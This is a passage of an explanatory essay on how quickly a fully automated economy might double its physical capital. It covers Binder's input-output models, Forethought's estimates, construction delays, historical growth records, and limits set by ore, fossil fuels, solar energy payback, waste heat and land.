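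Another option is to use more labour and less equipment. Binder estimates that robots and computing would cost only about 8 percent of the wages they replace, which makes it worth returning to methods that firms gave up when wages rose. He compares a 1947 steel mill that employed 50 workers with a 2017 mill that employed five but had far more machinery. American manufacturers raised output per worker mainly by adding machines, which increased the capital needed per unit of output. As a result, the economy's maximum self-reproduction rate has more than halved since 1947.

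To see how much old methods could help, Binder combined tables from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. A computer program chose the best year's method for each of 97 goods that are similar enough to compare, such as aluminium and electricity. The program could not mix methods within an industry, so picking a 1972 aluminium smelter also meant using 1972 construction firms and lawyers. Robots and computers always came from 2017.

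| Methods of production | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods | 0.68 | 12 months |
| The same, without provision for people | 0.88 | 9 months |
| Also with better management, cheaper capital and more robots in place of machinery | 1.28 to 1.41 | about 6 months |
| Best year's method for basic goods only, without provision for people | 1.12 | 7 months |
| Best year's method for all 97 goods, without provision for people and with better management and cheaper capital | 1.69 to 1.84 | about 5 months |

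From these results Binder estimates a rate between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

The slower half of that range has better support. The figure of 1.12 compares goods in tonnes or kilowatt-hours, and its only other adjustment is to leave out what people need. The fastest figures compare many goods by their inflation-adjusted value, which is weaker evidence of whether a 1987 machine can do a 2017 machine's job. They also depend on estimates of how far engineers could strip down each type of building and machine. The AI model Claude made those estimates, and Binder says they aren't based on measurements. Some of the equipment that industry has added since 1947 also controls pollution or makes products more precise, so it might be worth keeping in an automated economy.

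### Two shorter estimates

In their note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar also arrive at about a year, by two simpler methods. The first compares what factories produce with what they are worth:

doubling time = value of physical capital / value added per year.

American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. Dividing the capital by the value added gives about two years, which is how long the existing factories would take to produce their own value if the new ones stood idle until then. If new factories started work immediately, capital would grow at a rate of 2.6/5.4, or 0.48 per year, and double in 1.4 years. (The note gives the dollar figures in billions, which must be an error for trillions, and its summary table has the formula upside down.)

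Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two-year figure. The formula ignores human labour, which accounts for very roughly half of the cost of producing capital, and this on its own makes the estimated doubling time too short. They expect the gain from running factories day and night to outweigh this. Better management by AI could shorten the time by a further factor of two to four, so they estimate a doubling time of one year or less.

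Their second method is to calculate how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive per hour would do work worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

Robots cannot double in number as quickly as they pay for themselves. Today's robot prices are based on spreading the cost of a factory over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, each generation would need new factories, and that part of the cost would be about ten times higher. To keep up with a five-month doubling, builders would also have to finish factories in weeks instead of the one to two years it takes now. Davidson and Hadshar find that these problems largely disappear at a doubling time of around two years, and they settle on an estimate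 of one to two years. Cheap AI engineers and managers might halve the cost of a robot, which would bring the estimate back to about a year.

Another weakness of the second method is that it values the robot's work at a human wage, which would fall once robots were plentiful. Davidson and Hadshar give this method less weight than the first. Their main text suggests a doubling time of about a year, but their appendix concludes that it is probably "on the order of a few years".

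The agreement with Binder is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Binder's calculation is in effect a fuller version of the same comparison of capital and value added. It includes the power stations, mines and railways that factories depend on, which the manufacturing figures leave out. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt, who worked on an early version of the same project, with suggesting the comparison.

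### Whether growth would keep speeding up

With fixed technology, an automated economy would grow at a steady rate. If robots and factories became twice as easy to make, the same capital could produce twice as much new capital each year, and the growth rate would double. Davidson and Hadshar use learning curves to estimate how soon this might happen. They collected figures on how often production has to double before costs halve:

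| Industry | Doublings of production needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 |
| Energy | 2 to 10 |
| Agriculture | 2 to 10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Robots (an investment firm's figure, without raw data) | 1 |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |

They conclude that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. If the first doubling took a year and the growth rate stayed constant, nine doublings would take nine years and multiply the number of robots by 512. The same nine doublings would take seven years if the growth rate doubled after every five doublings, just over five years if it doubled after every three, and about two years if it doubled after every one.

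The last row and the row for the whole economy come from a study of how much research, rather than production, it takes to improve a technology. In those rows, a figure of 0.2 means that one doubling of research effort brings five doublings of performance. A reader of Forethought's note on LessWrong points out that chip costs usually fall by 20 to 30 percent when production doubles, so halving them takes two or three doublings of production.

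A bigger problem is that learning curves measure total cost, and much of the past fall in cost came from saving labour. Saving labour would hardly help in an economy with cheap robots. Growth would speed up only if each unit of output needed less capital, and by Binder's figures, American industry has needed more capital per unit of output since 1947. Engineers would have a strong incentive to save capital once it became the scarce input, and perhaps they would succeed as well as they did with labour. But we can't tell from historical learning curves how fast that would happen.

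All the main types of capital would also have to improve. In the example of machines and steel, halving the capital needs of only the machine factories raised the growth rate by about 40 percent. Davidson and Hadshar call this a major uncertainty in their calculation.

One proposed limit on how fast technology might ever allow very small, advanced machines to double in number is days or weeks. It is based on animals: fruit flies can double within days, and rats in about six weeks. One reader objects that evolution need not have found the fastest possible design. But the comparison may instead be too generous, because an animal grows by eating material that other organisms have already assembled, while a factory has to start from ore and sand or buy from another factory that does.

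### What the tables leave out

Input-output tables describe the average of old and new plants, but a growing economy has to build new ones. New plants often use better methods, which would make growth faster than Binder calculates. Depreciation would have the opposite effect, because the capital statistics subtract it from the value of equipment. If a ten-year-old lathe is worth half as much as a new one but cuts just as much metal, the statistics understate the cost of building the capacity to cut metal. This matters most in a fast-growing economy, where nearly all the equipment is new. The effect could be large, since Binder notes that much of the depreciation in the official figures reflects obsolescence rather than physical wear.

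Measuring inputs in dollars rather than tonnes is less of a problem than it seems. If the price of steel doubled in the two-industry example, each machine would contain 0.8 dollars' worth of steel rather than 0.4, but a dollar's worth of steel would take only 1 machine to produce rather than 2. The steel mill would still need 0.8 machines for every machine the economy made, so the growth rate would not change. The difficulty is that each industry groups different products together. "Machinery" includes both simple conveyors and precision machine tools, and an economy reproducing itself may need far more precision tools than today's average suggests.

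Computer chips are the most important example. The capital statistics cover only about 70 industries, so Binder's calculation treats a chip fab as having the average capital needs of a much broader industry, although advanced fabs are among the most expensive factories. One reader argued that advanced chips might be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital every year. Binder replied that chips are too small a part of the total to slow growth much, but said he had not investigated this in detail and that a larger industry's average could hide a bottleneck.

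The tenfold cost test partly answers this objection by showing that the economy could afford much more expensive chips, but it does not cover a shortage that more spending would relieve only slowly. A fab takes 19 months to build at Taiwanese speeds. If chip output had to double every year, the fabs under construction would need twice the capacity of all those in operation, and ASML would have to supply their most advanced machines. Another reader suggested that robots could use less advanced chips, which do not need ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. That would help a good deal if the AI that controls the robots could also run on such chips.

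Know-how does not appear in the tables either. Binder counts equipment and structures, but a fully equipped fab still has to raise its yield. The tables reflect breakdowns only in the average output of plants that experienced people ran and repaired in 2017, so they cannot show how often a fully automated steel mill would stop, or how long the machine factories that depend on it would wait. AI that could copy its experience from one plant to the next might do better than people on both counts, but nobody has run such a plant long enough to find out.

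Von Neumann's method also treats land and other natural resources as unlimited, according to the HET Website, a reference work on the history of economic thought. Binder estimates the effect of scarcer minerals and fuels separately.

Full automation is the most important assumption, though it needs to cover only manufacturing, construction, mining, energy supply and the services these use. Doctors and teachers could all remain human without slowing industrial growth. But the assumption does require robots that can do every job on a building site and in a machine shop, which today's robots cannot. Binder writes that economists who forecast slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation will not happen. He adds that this prediction may be right, but that it is "a claim about technology rather than economics".

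This fairly describes the disagreement with Jones and Tonetti, in whose own model growth explodes once machines can do everything. An economy with today's factories and sufficiently good robots could double in a year or two. None of the objections to the tables seems large enough to stretch that to 23 years, the doubling time at 3 percent growth. If new plants cost twice as much as the statistics suggest, for instance, the growth rate would fall by roughly half.

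Automated factories might not reproduce as fast as they could. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about this work. Someone who reposted the interview commented that it shows that an industrial explosion is possible but reveals very little about how likely one is. The maximum rate assumes an economy that puts everything it makes into making more. A reader of Binder's post asked who would want that, since people can use only so many cars. Others replied that governments might want it for an arms race, which has no natural point at which everyone has enough. Owners who wanted houses, holidays and medical care instead would choose slower growth, even if their robots could do every job.

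## How long the change from today's economy would take

An economy can reach its maximum self-reproduction rate only with the right mix of industries, and today's economies have a very different mix. Much of American output is things like health care and restaurant meals, which do not help to build factories. Forethought points out that only a small fraction of existing physical capital makes more capital. Perfect robots would remove the need for human workers, but machine tools and foundries would stay scarce until someone built more.

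### A simple formula

Suppose investors set up a fully automated sector inside an ordinary economy. The sector reinvests everything it makes, so its capital, K, grows at a rate g. Each year it also receives a share f of the ordinary economy's output, Y, which stays constant. Then

yearly increase in K = g × K + f × Y.

If the sector starts from nothing, its capital after t years is

K = (f × Y / g) × (e^(gt) − 1).

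Let v be the capital needed to produce one unit of output a year. The new sector matches the old economy, and total output has doubled, when K equals v × Y. Solving for t gives

t = ln(1 + g × v / f) / g.

Americans invest about 13 percent of GDP in buildings, equipment and housing, which is roughly the most that investors could divert. With f = 0.13 and illustrative values of g = 0.6 and v = 3, the first doubling takes 4.5 years. The automated sector starts slowly, producing 6 percent of today's output after one year, 17 percent after two and 72 percent after four.

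| Share of GDP invested in the automated sector | Years to double if g = 0.3 | If g = 0.6 | If g = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.9 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| 1% | 15.0 | 8.7 | 5.7 |
| 0.1% | 22.7 | 12.5 | 8.0 |

Cutting the investment from 13 percent of GDP to 0.1 percent delays the doubling by only eight years, because the sector soon grows mainly from its own output. A small group of determined investors could therefore overtake the existing economy in little more than a decade, if the robots worked and other firms were willing to sell machines to the group.

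The 4.5-year estimate could be too short, because most investment today replaces worn-out capital, and the old economy would shrink if investors diverted all of it. But three units of capital per unit of output (v = 3) is too high for a sector that makes mostly machines and metals. To grow at 0.6 a year from its own output, such a sector must need no more than 1/0.6, or about 1.7, units. With v = 1.7, the first doubling takes 3.6 years.

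### A model with 71 industries

The formula also treats output as interchangeable, as if a shoe factory could start making lathes. Binder avoids this with a model that divides the American economy into 71 industries. A planner decides at every moment how much of each industry's capacity to use and how much new capacity to build. Current production, repairs, new capital and households together cannot use more of any good than the economy produces. Household consumption and net exports stay at today's levels, so living standards stay the same. A computer then finds the plan that brings the economy to its fastest-growing mix at the largest possible size.

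The planner's ultimate goal hardly matters. Even a country that wanted as many shoes as possible in 20 years would do best to build machinery first and switch to shoes near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long journey saves time by taking the motorway even if it is out of the way.

In the model, output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because these industries are tiny compared with what rapid growth requires. Construction takes longer. Utilities, mainly electricity, are the slowest of the important industries to grow, because they are already large and need a lot of capital to expand. Binder treats utilities' output as the best single measure of the economy's size, because every industry uses energy.

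| How plants operate | Years until utilities' output doubles | Quadruples | Reaches eight times today's |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Round the clock, with stops for maintenance | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

These figures account for the cost of robots and computing but not for construction delays. If labour were free, the first doubling would come only about two months sooner. The number of robots passes 20 million after about four years, which broadly agrees with Denain and Rivière's separate estimates of how many humanoids factories could make.

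Tearing down existing buildings and machines for reuse would save a few months at most. The United States has about $50 trillion of fixed assets, but people are using most of them, and a block of flats contains little that a steel mill needs.

Physical goods would become more expensive at first. Binder expects investors to outbid one another for machinery and construction workers, which would bring idle factories back into use and might draw more people into factory work for a while. Gas turbine prices have already risen this way during the data-centre boom. Falling employment and cheap goods would therefore be poor early signs of an industrial explosion.

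The planner's perfect foresight is the model's least realistic feature. The planner starts building power stations on the first day for factories that will open years later. Real companies wait to see whether demand lasts, as the turbine makers have done. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that AI investors will likewise spend in stages, checking the returns from each before committing to the next.

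### Why delays cost more when growth is fast

Let r be the rate at which an economy would grow if new capital started work immediately, and d the delay in years between committing resources and using the finished plant. The plants that open today come from resources committed d years ago, when the economy was smaller. If the economy actually grows at a rate L, it was then smaller by a factor of e^(−L × d), so

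L = r × e^(−L × d).

L appears on both sides, so the equation is easiest to solve by trial and error. With r = 1 and a half-year delay, L is 0.70, because e^(−0.35) is also 0.70. With a two-year delay, L falls to 0.43.

| Growth rate without delay | With a half-year delay | One-year delay | Two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.030 | 0.029 | 0.028 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
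| 2 | 1.13 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

A two-year delay in building plants hardly matters at today's growth rates, because the economy was only about 6 percent smaller two years ago. If the economy were growing at 0.43 a year, it would have been less than half its present size two years ago, and correspondingly fewer plants would have been ordered then.

Delays also reduce the benefit of better machines. With a two-year delay, doubling r from 1 to 2 raises actual growth only from 0.43 to 0.60. Halving the delay while keeping r at 1 would raise it to 0.57. The doubling times of four to eight months in *The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore depend on very fast construction as well as on old, labour-intensive methods.

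The delay in the formula is shorter than the time it takes to build a plant. Builders commit materials gradually, so the average piece of steel or equipment sits idle for about half the construction period. A plant that takes a year to build therefore has a delay of about six months. In the full set of 398 industries, a two-year delay for buildings alone cuts the maximum growth rate from 0.79 to 0.49, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

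### How much people would have to save

If households consumed no more than they do now, investment would pass 60 percent of output by the second year and approach 90 percent by the fourth. Binder accepts that no real economy would hold consumption down for that long, and also ran versions that cap the share of output invested. In these, households receive the rest, and their consumption never falls below today's level. The table shows how many years electricity and other utilities take to double when plants run round the clock, with the time to quadruple in brackets.

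| Largest share of output invested | No delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 2.4 (3.8) | 4.1 (6.0) | about 5.6 (7.8) |
| 50% | 2.6 (4.5) | 4.3 (6.6) | 5.8 (8.4) |
| 30% | 3.8 (6.6) | 5.3 (8.5) | 6.7 (over 10) |

Binder considers four to five years most plausible for the first doubling. With half of output invested and a half-year delay, the second doubling takes only 2.3 years, because by then the economy has most of the machinery it lacked at the start. Investing more than 70 percent of output barely speeds up growth, since the machinery and metals industries cannot expand any faster.

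Half of output is a lot to invest, given that private investment in the United States is about 18 percent of GDP. If investment were limited to 20 percent of output, the first doubling would take nearly six years even without delays.

People might save more if returns were much higher. In the standard economic model of saving, people who care about the future almost as much as the present save about 1/η of output, where η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. *The AI Industrial Explosion* cites estimates of η between 1 and 2, which imply saving between half of output and all of it. These estimates come from economies growing by a few percent a year, so they are weak evidence about one that doubles every two years. People who feared a war or another catastrophe would choose to save less, although their governments might force them to save more.

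Rivalry between countries would also encourage reinvestment. Suppose two equal countries could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year by reinvesting all their output. If one did so and the other reinvested only half, the first would have more than twice the other's output after two years. Reinvesting more means consuming less at first, but in Binder's model, consumption in an economy that invests 60 to 80 percent of its output overtakes consumption in a low-saving economy within a few years.

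### Record build times

*The AI Industrial Explosion* uses Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, which it describes as built in 168 days, as an example of how fast construction can already be. The factory took longer than that, because Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time* reports 168 *working* days from permits to the electricity connection. Tesla broke ground in January 2019 and announced about nine months later, in late October, that it had begun trial production. Lin-gang Special Area's *Tesla Shanghai Gigafactory marks 4 million vehicles* reports that a second Tesla plant in the same district also took nine months from the start of construction to its first product. Nine months of building still gives an effective delay of under half a year, so Binder's central assumption still holds. But Tesla had unusually quick permits and loans from state-owned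 banks.

The AI company xAI built its Colossus data centre in Memphis in 122 days, after others had estimated 24 months, and doubled the number of chips in another 92 days, according to xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*. R&D World notes that the company used an abandoned Electrolux factory, so it did not have to construct a building. Epoch AI assumes that data centres typically need about 150 days between a finished roof and first operation. Compared with that stage alone, 122 days is fast, especially for such a large installation, but not extraordinary.

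Large projects that start from bare ground take much longer. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the largest American sites take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt. *Compute scaling will slow down* estimates that very large power plants take two to three years and new leading-edge chip plants four to five, including permits. Electricity is the slowest important industry in Binder's model. If new power plants took two years or more to build, their effective delay would be at least a year, and the right-hand column of the table would be the better guide. The first doubling would then take about six years.

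### The fastest physical growth on record

During the Second World War, some American industries grew as fast as anything in Binder's model. Tank production rose from 309 in 1940 to 29,500 in 1943, doubling about every five and a half months, according to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *McNair Paper 50, Chapter 9* (1996). Floor space for making aircraft increased almost 13-fold. These industries were tiny before the war and could take plants, workers and materials from the rest of the economy, much as machinery does in the model.

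Total output grew far more slowly. In January 1943, American industrial production was 89 percent above its level just before the war began in 1939, Time magazine reported. That is a growth rate of about 0.19 a year, part of which was recovery from the Depression. Gross national product, which also counts services and farming, rose by 52 percent between 1939 and 1944, according to *Industrial Mobilization*.

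The highest peacetime growth rates are slightly lower. South Korea's physical capital grew by about 13.2 percent a year at its peak, and China's electricity production by 14.2 percent a year from 2004 to 2007. Both figures come from an engineer's blog post, *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, so they are approximate. The table converts them to continuous rates.

| Case | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
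|---|---|---|
| South Korea's physical capital, at its peak | 0.12 | 5.6 years |
| China's electricity production, 2004–2007 | 0.13 | 5.2 years |
| US industrial production, 1939 to January 1943 | 0.19 | 3.7 years |
| Binder's first doubling (half of output invested, half-year delay) | 0.16 | 4.3 years |
| Binder's second doubling, on the same assumptions | 0.30 | 2.3 years |
| Binder's maximum rate with half-year delays | 0.58 | 1.2 years |

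The first doubling would be fast but not unprecedented, so for the first four years electricity statistics might look much like China's in the 2000s. The second doubling would be more than twice as fast as China's peak rate and about one and a half times as fast as American industry's rate during the war. The maximum rate, which assumes that people reinvest everything, is three times the wartime rate and more than four times the Chinese and Korean rates.

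### Does scarce labour explain the gap?

A shortage of workers did not set the early pace of American war production. The country had 8.1 million unemployed people in 1940, and manufacturers added 6.4 million workers between 1939 and 1944. The War Production Board's *War Production in 1944* (1945) describes 1944 as the first year in which materials and plant were largely sufficient. Labour became the one really tight resource only then, and the shortages were mostly of particular skills in particular places. Chinese industry in the 2000s could also draw on hundreds of millions of farm workers.

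The use of the extra output explains more of the gap. War spending rose from under 2 percent of American national output in 1939 to 40 percent in 1944, but most of it bought weapons, which produce nothing. Spending on factory construction doubled each year to almost $8.5 billion in 1942, then declined from late that year. Even with robots, Binder's model gives a first doubling time of 6.7 years if people invest 30 percent of output and new capital takes a year to come into use. All three historical cases were faster. American industry had idle plants to restart, and South Korea and China could buy machinery abroad, whereas Binder's model holds net exports fixed.

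Labour matters more for how long such growth can last. In 1944, when industrial production was at its wartime peak, only 670,000 Americans were unemployed. With robots to staff new factories, growth could continue into a second and third doubling at rates no country has reached.

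## How far energy and raw materials limit growth

Companies usually mine the richest deposits first, so a growing economy has to work poorer ones. Growth also needs energy, which eventually becomes heat that the Earth has to radiate into space. These limits apply however many robots there are, but they take effect at very different stages of growth.

### Ore

When ore is half as rich, a mine has to dig and crush twice as much rock for each tonne of metal, so it needs about twice the machinery. Among the metals that industry uses in bulk, copper is the most likely to become a constraint. Copper ore averaged about 2 percent metal in 1900 and averages about 0.5 percent today. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's stock of buildings and machines would take about as much again. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates the effect on mining:

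| Size of the economy | Copper content of the ore | Mining capital needed per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.5% | 1 |
| 2 times | 0.37% | 1.4 times |
| 5 times | 0.25% | 2 times |
| 10 times | 0.15% | 3.3 times |

In rock containing less than about 0.1 percent copper, the copper atoms sit inside ordinary rock crystals, and extracting them would take perhaps 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Manufacturers could switch to aluminium long before miners had to use such rock. An aluminium wire needs 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper wire to carry the same current but weighs half as much, and most overhead power lines already use aluminium.

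Iron, the most important metal for a fast-growing economy, would need only 1.4 times as much mining capital per tonne in an economy ten times larger. Dysprosium, which helps strong magnets work at high temperatures, would need seven times as much. But mining is only about 1 percent of output, according to Binder, so more expensive metal slows growth very little. Realistic increases in the capital needed to mine metals over the first few doublings of the economy would lower the maximum growth rate by about 0.02 a year.

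### Oil, gas and coal

*The AI Industrial Explosion* also tests what happens if mines and wells need far more capital than they do now. The table gives the maximum annual growth rate when plants run round the clock.

| Capital needed | Oil and gas only | All mining and drilling |
|---|---|---|
| As today | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 2 times | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 5 times | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 10 times | 0.41 | 0.32 |

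At 0.32, the economy would double in 2.2 years rather than 11 months. Oil and gas cause most of the slowdown, and oil is the scarcer of the two. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels and could recover about 1,500 billion more. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that 500 billion barrels went into building the physical capital that exists today. Building as much again would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including the oil people burn in the meantime. At that rate, the oil would run out when the economy was two and a half to three times its present size, before it had doubled a second time. This limit applies to the world as a whole, so if only one country automated and could buy oil from the rest, its economy could double more times.

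Natural gas would last until the economy was about eight to ten times larger, and coal much longer, but burning them would seriously harm the climate well before they ran out. Building today's capital took about a third of all the oil and coal ever extracted. Doubling that capital twice would mean building three times as much as exists today, which with today's methods would take about as much oil and coal as people have extracted in all of history. If this happened within a decade, the climate would have very little time to adjust.

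### Switching to electricity

An economy that stopped burning fossil fuels would need about 42 percent more electricity. The next table shows how this would change the maximum growth rate if a single technology supplied all the power at projected 2030 costs.

| Energy supply | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels, as today | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Solar without storage | 0.68 | 1 year |
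| Nuclear | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
| Solar with four-hour batteries | 0.45 | 1.5 years |

Batteries cause two thirds of the slowdown from solar power. Four hours of storage does not last a night, so an economy that relied on solar alone would need more batteries or have to stop many factories after dark. At 2023 costs, the growth rate for solar with batteries is 0.37 per year, a doubling time of 1.9 years.

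Solar power also starts from a small base. The world had nearly 3 terawatts (TW) of installed capacity at the end of 2025, including about 0.7 TW added that year, according to the *Fact Sheet* (2026) from IEA PVPS, the International Energy Agency's solar programme. At that growth rate, capacity doubles in about 2.6 years. But these ratings assume full sunshine. Averaged over day and night, panels produce roughly a sixth as much, or 0.5 TW. The world uses about 20 TW of energy in all forms, according to *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026). Electric motors waste less energy than engines, so solar would not have to replace all of it, but supplying even half would take more than four doublings.

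### Energy payback time

The energy payback time of a power source is how long it takes to produce as much energy as went into building it. If the payback time is T years and people use all the energy to build more capacity, then capacity grows by at most 1/T a year. If other uses take a share u of the energy, then

maximum growth rate = (1 − u) / T.

Today's solar panels take about a year, depending on location, to generate the energy used to make them, according to the *Photovoltaics Report* (2026) from Fraunhofer ISE, a German solar research institute. An energy system built from them would take at least about eight months to double if all its energy went into making more panels, or 17 months if half went to other uses.

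Binder calculates from American input-output tables that a power sector built entirely from solar farms would have a longer payback time of 1.6 years. Today's mostly fossil-fuelled power sector pays back in about a month because the fuel already contains the energy. This difference explains why electrification slows growth. Even free energy would raise the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year in a version of the model without construction delays or provision for human workers, because industries such as steel and machine tools then become the constraint.

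### A solar panel that lasts one year

Much of the material in a solar panel is there to protect it outdoors for decades, and such durability is worth little in a fast-growing economy. Binder therefore designed a solar power system to last only one year. Its panels are sheets of plastic film, weighing about 100 grams per square metre, that a machine unrolls on the ground and staples down. A square metre takes 4.1 million joules to make and delivers 40 watts on average, so it pays back in

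4,100,000 / 40 = about 102,000 seconds, or 28 hours.

Batteries, converters and a 1,000-kilometre power line raise the payback time to about ten days. The factories that make all this take energy to build too. In a fast-growing economy most factories are new, so the energy that went into them is spread over fewer panels. By Binder's estimates,

payback time in days = 10.4 + 154 × g,

where g is the growth rate per day. Growth can be no faster than 1 divided by the payback time, which gives a rate of 0.054 a day, a payback time of 19 days and a doubling time of 13 days. Allowing for the time it takes to process materials and build factories lengthens the doubling time to 16 days.

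Nobody has built such a system. The panels use perovskite tandem cells, which stack two thin layers of light-absorbing crystals. They have converted 28 percent of sunlight into electricity in laboratories, but manufacturers do not yet produce them at scale. A catalyst that the batteries need has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. The 16-day figure also assumes that materials move between plants without delay. If every transport step took 12 days, the doubling time would rise to as much as a month. The AI model Claude estimated how much material each factory would need and how long each would take to build.

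Even if these estimates are several times too optimistic, energy would not prevent an advanced economy from doubling every few months, but other industries might. Binder thinks chips, robots and vehicles could be harder to expand this fast because they need longer supply chains and more precise manufacturing.

Caesium and iodine, which the cells' light-absorbing layers contain, would run short first. A 100 TW system, five times today's energy use, would need about 9 million tonnes of iodine, but known reserves are 6.3 million tonnes. It would also need 310,000 tonnes of caesium, against reserves of at most 190,000. Companies could extract iodine from seawater at a higher cost, and engineers could probably design cells without caesium. Tin would run short before the system reached 1,000 TW.

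These quantities cover one set of panels, which lasts a year. Without recycling, an 18 TW system would use up today's iodine reserves in about four years, even if the system never grew.

### How much animals prove

Forethought estimates that machines might ultimately double in number within days or weeks, based on how fast fruit flies and rats reproduce. Two fruit flies could in theory become 202 in eight days. Some bacteria double in hours, but Forethought considers them too simple to build complex machines.

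The comparison with flies shows that physics allows complicated things to reproduce quickly. It is very weak evidence about industry, because flies produce only more flies, while an industrial system would also have to make furnaces, copper wire and computer chips. Binder's solar design is better evidence because it lists the materials and processes required, though only for the energy system.

Forethought also asks whether robots would fill the Earth before they reached such speeds. Five percent of the sunlight that reaches the planet could power 100 trillion robots at 100 watts each. Reaching that number from 100,000 robots would take about 30 doublings. Forethought extrapolates learning curves over that whole range and concludes that the doubling time would fall to between hours and days. This is a very long extrapolation, since even solar panels have gone through only about 11 doublings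 since 2000. Binder expects a robot to use about 1,000 watts, which would reduce the maximum to 10 trillion robots.

### Waste heat

Those robots would use 10,000 TW, and nearly all of it would end up as heat. Fossil and nuclear power release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel, so the Earth has to warm until it radiates the extra heat into space. About 173,000 TW of sunlight reaches the Earth, which reflects 30 percent and absorbs about 121,000 TW. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, estimate the warming with a formula that amounts to

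warming in °C = 288 × [(1 + H / 121,000)^(1/4) − 1],

where H is the added heat in terawatts and 288 is the Earth's average surface temperature in kelvins. The fourth root appears because a surface radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature.

| Doublings of energy use | Energy use | Share of absorbed sunlight | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 TW | 0.02% | 0.01 °C |
| 3 | 160 TW | 0.1% | 0.1 °C |
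| 6 | 1,280 TW | 1% | 0.8 °C |
| 9 | 10,240 TW | 8% | 6 °C |
| 12 | 81,920 TW | 67% | 40 °C |

After six doublings, waste heat would add 2.5 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, almost as much as the 2.7 watts that human greenhouse gas emissions add today. After nine doublings, the warming would reach 6 °C. That might cause a global collapse of biodiversity, according to ecological models that Balbi and Lingam cite. They expect the formula to underestimate the warming, because it leaves out changes in the atmosphere.

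Nuclear fusion would still release heat, so it would not avoid this limit even with abundant fuel. By Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, the oceans contain enough deuterium, a fusion fuel, for 25 billion years at today's rate of energy use.

Solar power adds less heat than nuclear or coal power, because the Earth would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway. Suppose 100 units of sunlight fall on ground that reflects 30 of them. A perfectly black panel would absorb all 100, so the Earth would gain 30 units of heat. If the panel is 25 percent efficient, it produces 25 units of electricity, so each unit of electricity adds 1.2 units of heat. A nuclear or coal plant that turns a third of its heat into electricity adds 3 units of heat per unit of electricity. Balbi and Lingam give a figure of 0.3 for solar, which they describe as a lower bound because it ignores the limited efficiency of real panels.

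On these assumptions, solar power would allow only a little over one extra doubling before the heat reached the same level. Power sent down from panels in space would not have even this advantage, because it would come from sunlight that would otherwise have missed the Earth. Moving the energy-intensive work into space would avoid the problem.

### Land and environmental damage

At 40 watts per square metre, 20 TW of solar power would need about 500,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Spain or 0.3% of the world's land. After six doublings of power output, panels would cover a fifth of all land, and after a little more than eight, all of it. Losses in batteries and power lines would increase the area needed.

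Some of the damage would grow faster than the economy. If an economy ten times larger used ten times as much copper, mined from ore containing 0.15 percent copper, miners would have to process about 33 times as much ore as today. At 20 TW, the one-year panels would leave about 50 million tonnes of worn-out film a year, containing roughly a million tonnes of lead.

*Two Murphys, Part 3* (2026), a post on the blog Do the Math, argues that even inexhaustible sunlight cannot sustain industry forever, because people would have to keep mining to replace worn-out equipment. This is a serious objection to permanent growth, especially if solar panels last only a year, but it does not show that the need for mining would prevent the first few doublings of industry.

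### Which limits come first

| Limit | When it becomes serious | What could ease it |
|---|---|---|
| Climate damage from fossil fuels | first two doublings | solar, wind or nuclear power |
| Oil supply | second doubling | electricity, gas or coal |
| Caesium and iodine for thin panels | third doubling of energy use, or earlier without recycling | seawater, other cell designs |
| Natural gas supply | after about three doublings | electricity or coal |
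| Copper | fourth doubling | aluminium |
| Waste heat | sixth to ninth doubling of energy use | solar power, moving work into space |
| Land for solar power | sixth to eighth doubling of energy use | nuclear power, more efficient panels |

Only fossil fuels pose a serious resource problem in the economy's first two doublings. Replacing them would slow growth, but the economy could still double in about a year and a half if people reinvested everything. In those early years, the supply of turbines, transformers and other equipment would probably limit growth more than the supply of raw materials.

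Waste heat is a distant problem only if growth is slow. Energy use has grown by about 2.1 percent a year since 1964, and at that rate six doublings would take nearly 200 years. If the first doubling after full automation took four and a half years and each of the next five took one and a half to three years, all six would take 12 to 20 years.

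## How much abundance better production could bring

There is enough energy and raw material for industrial output to double several more times. Whether that would amount to abundance depends on how much people want and who receives the output. Some of that growth may not require robots, because people could also get more out of existing factories and building sites.

### Ten times today's output

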